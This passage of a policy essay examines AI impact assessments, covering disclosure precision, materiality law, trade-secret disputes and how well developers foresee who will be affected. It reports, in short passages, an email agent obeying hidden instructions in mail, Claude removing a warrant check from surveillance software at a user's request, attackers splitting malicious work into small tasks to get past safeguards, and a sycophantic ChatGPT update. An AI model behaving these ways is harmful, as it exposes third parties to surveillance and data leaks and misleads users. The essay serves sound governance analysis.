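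Public comment lets people speak for themselves. It works best before a project begins, but Memphis residents got a hearing only after the turbines were running. It also favours people with free time and strong opinions, and it is easy to manipulate. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI now makes it easy to write millions of comments that all sound different. An agency should look for new facts and arguments in the comments, and treat the number on each side as very weak evidence of what the public wants.

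Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim, to free, prior and informed consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, requires governments to consult them through their own institutions to obtain this consent before approving projects that affect their land. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means early enough to influence the decision. Under the definition of "informed" from a 2005 workshop of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, people should learn a project's size, pace, duration, location and reversibility, and see a preliminary assessment of its effects. This is more than Article 27 of the AI Act requires a bank to disclose about its credit-scoring system, and the information goes directly to the people affected.

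In January 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta objected in an open letter that it hadn't been properly consulted about Wonder Valley, a planned data centre park that could eventually use 7.5 gigawatts of power. Communities can have a say over data too. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of recordings of Māori speakers and decides who may use them to build speech software.

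Governments often object that a right to refuse would give one community a veto over projects that benefit many others. Indigenous groups reply that if the government can go ahead anyway, it has only consulted them. In a 2007 case from Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact and consultation for smaller ones. It can also be unclear who speaks for a people. Among the Wet'suwet'en in British Columbia, several elected councils signed agreements with the builder of a gas pipeline that hereditary chiefs opposed.

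This kind of consent would be hard to extend to the people who email the mail company's customers. It rests on a people's right to govern itself and its ties to particular land, and the correspondents have no shared territory or institution. The nearest substitute might be an organisation they already trust with one part of their lives. A patients' association, for instance, could negotiate over how the agent handles medical letters, but it would have no authority to speak for tenants or job applicants.

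## How precise must a disclosure be for a reviewer to act on it?

A reviewer acting for the email agent's correspondents needs a detail if it could change what she does or let someone check a claim she relied on. She usually needs the categories of people affected, the number in each, and a few names. There are good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as the exact text of a working attack, but companies often want to withhold much more.

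### Starting from the decision

A reviewer can usually approve a system, limit it to certain users or tasks, require safeguards, or refuse it. A disclosure needs a detail if changing that detail might change the reviewer's decision. The number of customers easily meets this test, while the brand of the company's servers normally does not.

Some details matter because they let people check the company's claims. If the reviewer approves the agent because the company forecasts ten errors a day, the disclosure must define an error and explain how the company will count errors. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. Only claims that affected her decision need this detail, since companies would otherwise have to report anything that is easy to count.

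*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends a similar approach to testing AI. Before choosing a test, an organisation writes down what matters to the people involved and which decisions the results will inform, such as whether to start a pilot, expand it or shut the system down. The paper's example is a railway operator that wants software to rank job applicants. An accuracy score wouldn't show that busy recruiters look mainly at the top of the list, which could decide who gets an interview. The operator would have to watch recruiters use the software to find that out.

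### The email agent in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agent sends 20 messages a day for each customer, and one message in 10,000 wrongly reveals somebody's data (a "leak"). The mail company could launch with 5,000 customers or with all 500,000.

| | 5,000 customers | 500,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per day | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Leaks per day | 10 | 1,000 |
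| Leaks per year | 3,650 | 365,000 |
| What a reviewer might do | Approve, if staff investigate every leak and tell the people concerned | Refuse, or require customers to approve each message |

Describing the people affected as "users and their contacts" would be accurate in both cases but would not show the hundredfold difference between them. With the numbers, the reviewer can also work out what would make the larger launch acceptable. The company would have to cut the error rate to one message in a million to keep that launch to ten leaks a day.

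An estimate is precise enough if every number in its range would lead the reviewer to the same decision. If she would accept up to 50 leaks a day, a forecast of 5 to 30 is precise enough, and so is a forecast of 300 to 3,000. A forecast of 20 to 200 is not, because it includes numbers on both sides of her limit, and she should ask for more testing. A company can therefore often meet the requirement with a rough calculation.

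The number of messages in the company's test is a small detail that could also easily change the reviewer's decision. If the true rate is one leak in 10,000 messages, a test of 1,000 messages will find no leaks about 90% of the time, so the reviewer would learn almost nothing from "we found no leaks in testing". A test of 30,000 messages would miss the problem only about 5% of the time.

Names help in fewer cases. Suppose 800 of the agent's daily messages quote letters from one family court. At the same error rate, one would leak every 12 or 13 days, and it might reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. The reviewer could tell the company to keep the agent away from that court's letters, but only if she knew which court. The same goes for a hospital whose letters often reach customers. A list of individual correspondents wouldn't help her choose between approval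 and refusal.

### Objections to this test

A reviewer can't always say in advance what would change her mind. If she has never heard of instructions hidden in emails, she won't ask about them. The company has seen its own test results, so it has to judge what she would want to know, and it may persuade itself that an awkward result is unimportant. It should therefore disclose whatever a reasonable reviewer would consider important, and she should be able to ask follow-up questions.

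Reviewers with little power can also act on a disclosure. A bank doesn't need approval from the authority that receives its Article 27 assessment, so one could argue, much as Justice Sotomayor did about the railway in Utah, that no detail can change the authority's decision. But the authority still chooses which banks to investigate and which complaints to take seriously, so the assessment should include any figure that would affect those choices.

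Small effects are harder to deal with. A reviewer who approves 50 email agents one at a time, each with ten leaks a day, has allowed 500 leaks a day, though no file shows that total. If all 50 run on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. Companies should therefore name the model and their main suppliers, even if those names wouldn't change the decision about any one product. This requires slightly more than the test does, unless the test also covers the reviewer's later decisions about other products.

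Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. A reviewer who reads "1,000 leaks a day" may not realise that the company tested the agent on its own staff's tidy mailboxes. Giving a range and briefly explaining where it came from would reduce this risk, though it wouldn't make the forecast more accurate.

### How people use an assessment

An experiment on AI impact assessments suggests that presentation affects how well people use the details they receive. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that sets out an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, and marks which groups each risk affects. They compared it with a longer report on the same subjects.

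The researchers recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read a card about one hypothetical supermarket system and a report about another. One system identifies shoppers by face at the checkout, and the other reads number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

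| Group | Average score with report | Average score with card | Average time with report | Average time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Most participants in each group preferred it (70% of members of the public, 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts). Some participants wanted the detail of the report, and one developer worried that the simple card might leave out part of the big picture.

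The scoring probably favoured the card. To get top marks, an email had to make a clear recommendation and cover subjects such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. These are also the card's headings, so a writer could do well by covering each one in turn. The researchers also didn't judge whether a recommendation was right, so a compliance expert could get full marks for endorsing a system that a more careful reader would have stopped.

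The two documents contained much the same content, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers need less information. The designers made the card more specific as they worked on it, for example by replacing "facial data" with "facial images". They also added a code that links to the full report. The mail company could similarly put the number of leaks on the first page and the calculation behind it in an appendix.

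A reviewer also needs to know whether she can trust the calculation. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting. An audit checks a company's statements against its records, while "assurance" also examines how the company produces those records. An auditor might confirm that the mail company had logged ten leaks a day. An assurance team would also interview the staff who keep the log, and might find that they record only leaks somebody complained about. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the method works and call for larger and longer studies.

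### Materiality and boilerplate

American securities law has used a similar test since *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to her, but it doesn't have to change her vote. The justices rejected a looser test that covered any fact she *might* consider important, because they feared that companies would bury shareholders in trivial information to protect themselves from lawsuits.

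In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size, so a company may have to disclose an unlikely event if it would be large enough. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of a cold remedy for not disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court let the case proceed because a reasonable investor might care about a few reports if they were serious enough. Three leaked medical letters in a small pilot could matter to a reviewer for the same reason.

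Forecasts get extra protection, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make any. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Standard warnings don't count, so "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't be enough for the email agent. A meaningful warning might be "In tests, about one message in 10,000 revealed data to the wrong person, usually when two contacts had the same surname." The Act also protects a forecast with a poor warning unless investors can show that the company knew the forecast was false, which weakens the incentive to write a good one.

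A warning that a problem may happen can mislead readers if it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers see users' private data for about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over this. A mail company whose agent has already leaked a patient's letter during a pilot shouldn't write that the agent "may" reveal personal information.

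Companies that are legally required to disclose their risks still write boilerplate. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that the typical report had roughly doubled in length, with more boilerplate and repetition and less specific information. Risk factors were one of three subjects that accounted for most of the growth.

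Specific warnings seem more useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu counted the names, places, dates and amounts in companies' risk factors and adjusted for length. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more of these details, and analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks. Other differences between the companies may partly explain the link. Counting names and numbers is also a crude measure, since a company could score well by listing its office addresses.

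Securities law protects investors, so its standard for what is important can't simply carry over to AI. A thousand leaks a day might barely affect the mail company's share price if most of the victims never find out. The disclosure would have to cover what a reasonable reviewer acting for the people affected would want to know.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies have challenged even fairly general disclosure rules. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on training data. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI still called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they aren't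 public.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he found only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and didn't find the law constitutional.

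If other courts take the same view, a company that wants secrecy will have to explain what it would lose by disclosing a particular item. The mail company could make a good case for withholding a list of its business customers, because a competitor could try to poach them. It would struggle to argue that the number of leaks is a trade secret, because nobody could learn from it how to build an email agent. Lawmakers can also reduce the risk of such claims by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish, as California did in SB 53. LawAI describes this provision as a "safety valve".

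xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome may depend on which of three tests the courts apply, as Lawfare explains. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is for commercial speech and requires a law that directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers factual, uncontroversial information about a company's products or services. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Bernal's reasons for choosing intermediate scrutiny, one of which was that courts have made little use of *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertising. xAI lost at this stage even under the stricter of the two commercial tests.

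The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), is a bigger obstacle to impact assessments in the United States. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment, because companies had to give their opinions on a contested subject. The attorney general would have kept the assessments confidential, but this did not change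 the court's conclusion.

This gives American lawmakers a legal reason to prefer figures. The number of messages an agent sends and the number of leaks in testing are facts about a product. Whether the agent treats tenants unfairly is partly a matter of opinion, so a law that made the mail company answer that question would probably be harder to defend. A reviewer may need to consider fairness too, and she could form her own opinion about it if the company had to give her separate error rates for tenants and landlords.

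### What security can justify

Secrecy is easier to defend when publication would help an attacker, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and their public statement didn't name the affected algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms either.

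A bank should move to the newer standards whether or not it knows the names. Knowing them might help it decide which systems to move first, but if they were published, attackers would also learn where to look, so withholding them for a while seems reasonable.

The public statements left out how long the current encryption is likely to last, which would be more useful to know. On 2 December, three US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while one of them, the National Security Agency, separately described a "significant threat". A security executive told ITPro, for its article *Confused by warnings?*, that these statements address different questions. An adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them years later, so the danger depends on how long the messages must stay secret.

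A bank can look for clues in other organisations' deadlines, but these differ. OpenAI and Anthropic's own move had been several years away, but they brought it forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The deadlines may differ because some organisations can replace their software faster, or because some are more worried. Even a wide range from the NSA, such as "at least three years", would have helped a bank with medical or pension records to plan.

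Vague warnings also encourage speculation. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi describes days of rumours, some unfounded, before the official statements. On 3 December, a day after the agencies' warning, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common encryption method. Anyone trying to guess which algorithms were weak would have noticed. If companies have to replace something in public, they may not be able to keep the reason secret for long.

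But early publication can also cause confusion. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Anthropic first privately shared its separate findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. It published the papers on 30 November so that outside experts could check the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date for publishing the methods behind the other discoveries.

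### Giving reviewers more than the public

Charnock and colleagues' proposal for internal AI, a full account for regulators and a summary for the public, could settle many of these conflicts for other systems too. For the email agent, the division might look like this:

| Subject | Public version | Reviewer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Expected number per day, as a range | The calculation and the test records |
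| Hidden instructions | How often the agent obeyed them in testing | The exact wording that worked |
| Hospitals and courts | How many of each the agent will deal with | Names, where a safeguard depends on them |
| Business customers | Types of business | The largest customers, by name |

The main objection to showing the full assessment only to the regulator is that nobody else can point out weaknesses, such as a missing number. Snap's early assessments omitted the number of users, and the public learned this only when the regulator published its decision, more than a year after the chatbot's launch. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, which announces its court brief against xAI's First Amendment claim, quotes one of the institute's legal fellows as saying that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what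 the public learns about them.

Publishing a full assessment can make it less candid, because the company may expect to see it quoted in a lawsuit. A confidential version may be franker, but that helps only if the regulator has the time and skill to read it. A short public version at least gives outsiders something to question.

SB 53 offers a partial solution. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could add an expiry date for each omission and have an independent assessor confirm that the public version fairly summarizes the full one. For the email agent, the company could keep the wording of a successful attack secret until it had fixed the fault. It should publish the expected number of leaks from the start, because that figure would be of little use to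 an attacker and is the one that people who write to the company's customers have most reason to question.

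## How well can developers foresee who will be affected?

Developers can probably foresee most of the kinds of people their systems will affect. They are much worse at foreseeing how many people will be affected, or what a determined outsider will do with a system. There is little direct evidence for AI because companies rarely record, before a launch, whom they expect to affect, so there is little to check afterwards. Environmental assessors and drug regulators have kept better records, which give some idea of how far to trust a forecast.

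### What happened after the environmental statements

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, went back to 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited sites, interviewed people and read documents to compare 865 predictions with what had happened. They could check 488, and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate.

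That percentage leaves out the 377 predictions that couldn't be checked, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. Of all 865 predictions, the assessors got about 44% right or nearly right and about 12% wrong, and the accuracy of the rest is unknown. A statement that an email agent "may affect members of the public" would also be too vague to check.

The assessors overlooked few impacts, though. Wood and colleagues found only six that nobody had predicted. They may have missed others, since it is easier to check a predicted impact than to notice an unpredicted one, but even several times six would be small compared with 865.

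Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, applied a harder test, setting aside the many vague statements and keeping only critical predictions with a testable figure. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points. This measures how close the figures came to the outcomes, not the share of predictions that were right, so it isn't comparable with the British 79%. If accuracy means the ratio between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 44 tonnes of dust from a mine that produced 100 would score 44%.

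The predictions averaged 33% accuracy when the impact turned out more severe than expected, and 53% when it was as expected or milder.

EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly says the wider research shows that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often get its size wrong. It also notes that they tend to hide their uncertainty, partly to look confident and avoid challenge.

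The mail company should expect to do worse than these assessors. A new road is much like earlier ones, so an assessor can start from a familiar list of effects such as noise, dust, run-off and lost habitat. The first company to sell an email agent has no such list, and its product can change every month.

### Drugs that surprised their regulators

Drug companies must test new medicines on volunteers before selling them, but regulators still find serious problems afterwards. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been subject to at least one major safety action. The actions were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 safety announcements.

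Other studies give very different percentages, mostly because they count different things. *How safe are new drugs?* counted only withdrawals, and found 22 among 528 drugs (4.2%) approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counted lesser warnings, and found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) needed some safety action. Those drugs were approved early, on limited evidence, so one would expect more surprises. But an AI company could similarly make its forecasts look very good by counting only the products it had to withdraw.

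European regulators disagreed about which drugs had unexpected safety problems. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covered 185 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 53 (28.6%) later had a safety warning or a withdrawal in at least one of four countries. All four national regulators acted on only 17 of the 53. The French regulator acted on 50 and the Spanish one on 21. The drugs presumably had much the same effects on patients in both countries, so the number of unexpected problems found depends partly on which regulator is looking for them.

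Haste may also matter. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had about 2.2 times the rate of later safety events, and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had about 1.9 times the rate. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the others, perhaps because they were easy cases, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

The first safety event typically came 4.2 years after a drug's approval. Most leading AI models have a successor within a year, so an effect that took four years to notice would come to light long after the model that caused it had gone out of use. The developer of a general-purpose model also knows less about who will use it than a drug company, which knows that doctors will prescribe its product to people with a particular illness.

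### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, hadn't realised that ChatGPT had launched.

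Other recollections are similar. Business Insider reports that the team expected the real excitement to come with its next model, GPT-4. Willison (2025) quotes John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's creators, who had expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to become mainstream. These people knew the product better than anyone, and those in the betting pool had good reason to guess honestly, but their guesses were still off by a factor of at least ten.

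By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, about 10% of the world's adults. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million messages by subject and purpose, without any person reading them. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Messages unrelated to work rose from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day, and their share of the total went from 53% to 73%.

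Most of that shift came from existing users changing their habits, not from new kinds of customer. A company that carefully surveyed its customers in June 2024 could have forecast an even split between work and personal use and been badly wrong a year later, even if every customer had stayed. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of use for work kept falling until December 2025.

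ChatGPT's users changed too. Among active users whose names suggested a gender, the share with masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's later figures, in *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, show people over 35 sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

One company's customers are also a poor guide to another's. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming. They put the figure for work-related Claude conversations at 33%, citing a paper by Handa and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic's Economic Index, a continuing study of how people use Claude. The ChatGPT figure covers all messages, not just those for work, but even if all programming messages on ChatGPT had been for work, they would have made up only about 16% of its work messages. A developer that used Anthropic's figures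 to forecast its own product's effects might prepare for programmers but find that its users are students.

What people use chatbots for also varies by country. A second paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness was a leading personal subject in all four countries, but the others varied. Pakistanis often asked about religion or translated between Urdu and English, Nigerians favoured creative writing and current affairs, and Brazilians reflected on themselves. Developers listing affected groups in California could easily omit Pakistani families who act on a chatbot's religious advice.

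A small percentage can still involve many people. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's study, or about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volumes. The share also depends on how the category is defined. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) cites a Washington Post analysis in which about 10% of chats seemed to be about emotions. Both figures could be right, because someone can write emotionally about a job or an illness without discussing a relationship.

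These studies describe ordinary users better than the people a reviewer might worry about most. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts, so their percentages don't cover children or most of the people OpenAI caught misusing the product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has newer figures, up to September 2026, but excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. None of these figures include third parties. If a user pastes in a letter from her sister and asks for a reply, the study records a writing task but doesn't record that the sister was involved.

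### One customer and 25 million SIM cards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption.

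The surveillance platform can also write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but Claude removed the warrant check from that part of the software at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but not the surveillance, because the platform runs on local machines with a different AI model.

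Usage statistics would probably have recorded this customer as a programmer. Programming is an intended use of nearly every large model, and most of the code people write with them is harmless. A developer who knows only that a customer writes software can therefore tell almost nothing about whom the software will affect. This customer's software affected most people in Mali with a phone, and probably few of them had ever dealt with Anthropic.

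Anthropic's usage policy already banned surveillance without consent, so the company had foreseen this kind of use in general terms. It could also have said that journalists, dissidents and opposition politicians were likely targets. It could hardly have named Mali, or guessed that one person could do the work of an engineering department. A list of prohibited uses is a kind of forecast, usually of broad categories, although companies don't present it as one.

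Some of the people affected were even further from the intended target. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach officials and drone makers connected with Ukraine. Other guests' traffic also passed through the attackers' servers. In a separate case, criminals breached a software provider and took data from about 200 of its business customers. To foresee such victims, a developer would have to imagine an attack on one organisation and then work out who depended on it.

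Anthropic chose these cases because they were new or notable and says they aren't typical misuse, so they don't show how often such misuse happens. Some operations also achieved much less than their size suggested. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have responded to them. A forecast based on the number of articles would have greatly overstated the effect on voters.

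### Four ways for a forecast to fail

A developer may not know what its model can do. Testing helps most with this, and is how a developer would discover that the email agent obeys hidden instructions. But a test finds only the kinds of behaviour it is designed to detect. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable when the same user broke the work into small tasks over later sessions. A safety test made up of single requests would have overstated how reliable those safeguards were.

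A developer may know its model well and still not know what people will use it for. Laboratory tests can't show this, because the testers choose the tasks. A trial with real customers reveals the common uses but will usually miss the rare ones. Suppose one customer in 100,000 plans to use an email agent to harass a former partner. A trial with 5,000 customers has about a 95% chance of including no such person, but the full customer base of 500,000 would probably include about five.

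Developers can also misjudge how many people will use a system. OpenAI's employees knew in 2022 that ChatGPT could answer questions and that people would ask them, but they greatly underestimated how many people would. Tests can measure the error rate per message, but not how many messages people will send. A trial can measure use per customer if the people in it resemble those who come later, but they often don't. For example, teenagers made up a larger share of Snap's chatbot users than of the subscribers who got it first.

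Effects that depend on how other people respond are the hardest to predict. The group behind the hotel attacks used AI agents to check whether security software had detected its malware. If it had been detected, the agents rewrote it until nothing detected it. Any detection rate measured before the group started doing this would soon have been out of date.

Ordinary people adapt too. Debt collectors might discover that the email agent answers every message within a minute, and write to its users five times as often. A patient who learns that software reads her doctor's mail might stop mentioning her symptoms. Testing before launch reveals little of this because those people don't yet know the agent exists. The company can hire security experts to play attackers, but finding people to play every landlord, doctor and debt collector would be much harder.

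These problems can occur together, and testing can then make a forecast look more reliable than it is. The company might know from 30,000 test messages that the agent misdirects one in 10,000. But if its guess about the number of customers could be wrong by a factor of ten, so could its forecast of daily errors, and testing more messages wouldn't help.

### Can people imagine harms in advance?

Researchers have tried several ways to get people to think about a system's possible harms before it exists. The table lists the criteria they used to judge the results.

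| Exercise | Who imagined the effects | What researchers assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements for the NeurIPS conference, 2020 | AI researchers, about their own papers | Subjects covered, and how specific and certain the statements were |
| Scenarios about AI and the news | 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators | Themes, and differences between the groups |
| *Particip-AI* | 295 members of the public | Uses, harms and benefits they described |
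| *AHA!* | Paid online workers and a language model | Variety and meaningfulness of 4,113 harms, and the opinions of nine professionals |
| *ECHO* | Members of the public and a language model | Which harms they associated with which kinds of bias |

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to describe the possible good and bad consequences of their research. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted a sample of these statements by subject, such as privacy or jobs, and by how authors expressed themselves. This analysis doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate, even when they were specific.

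Asking a wider range of people does seem to change the list of anticipated uses and effects. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had people write short stories about how generative AI might affect the news, and different groups expected different effects. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun and colleagues found that members of the public put more emphasis on uses in private life and society than the business-focused AI industry does. This finding fits the growth of personal use on ChatGPT quite well, but it barely counts as a prediction because more than half of ChatGPT messages were already unrelated to work by mid-2024.

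Language models can quickly produce long lists of possible harms. In *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca and colleagues created short stories that each combined a proposed AI system, a way it might go wrong and a person it might affect. They asked online workers and a language model to describe the harm in each story. The workers and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the method had suggested harms and affected people they wouldn't have thought of.

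Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali use a similar method in *ECHO* for AI in hiring and in diagnosing disease. Each story contains one kind of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. People and a language model then choose the harms that might follow. The method deliberately includes "passive stakeholders", who are affected by a system but have no part in building or running it. The email agent's outside correspondents would qualify. But the results show which harms people consider plausible, not which harms occur.

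None of these five exercises compared its list with later events. A language model can suggest 1,000 affected groups in a few minutes and will probably include some of the right ones, so a longer list isn't necessarily a better forecast. A proper test would record the list before launch, then count how many of the listed groups were affected and identify any affected groups the list missed. Someone could now do this for the 2020 conference statements, because several years of evidence have built up.

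Supporters reasonably answer that these exercises aren't meant to predict anything. Tantalaki and colleagues cite anticipatory governance, which encourages people to explore plausible effects early rather than forecast them with certainty. A list can be useful if it makes an engineer think about a patient she had forgotten, even if that patient never comes to harm. But if the mail company includes the list in its disclosure to show whom the agent will affect, a reviewer will treat it as a forecast and should know that nobody has tested the method.

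### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a real problem, but the commissioners could not have known how far cars would reshape towns.

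The email agent would follow the same pattern. Before launch, the company could decide in a single meeting to stop it from reading clinic letters. Three years later, clinics might have changed how they send results because most of their patients use agents, and blocking the agent from reading the letters would then disrupt thousands of appointments.

Critics question whether a technology's effects are as hard to foresee early on, and as hard to control later, as the dilemma suggests. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and doubt that they hold for modern research. The mail company, for instance, would have a sales plan before it had a finished product. Anyone who read that the company meant to sell to clinics would know, without predicting anything, that the agent would affect patients.

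Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people quote the dilemma but neglect the rest of Collingridge's work. That work was largely about keeping decisions flexible and reversible, and he never meant the dilemma as a reason to give up.

In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied YouTube comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, and found people working out what privacy meant to them as they discussed the device. A new technology can therefore change the standards by which people judge it. Someone who feels wronged today when software reads a letter she wrote might not mind in five years, or might mind much more, and developers can't tell which when they list the affected groups before launch.

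Some AI products are much harder to change after launch than others. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and doubts. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It could do this only because the model ran on its own servers. It couldn't have recalled a copy that someone had downloaded, just as Anthropic couldn't switch off the platform in Mali. Careful forecasting therefore matters most when the developer will lose control of the product at launch.

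### When "unforeseeable" means that nobody looked

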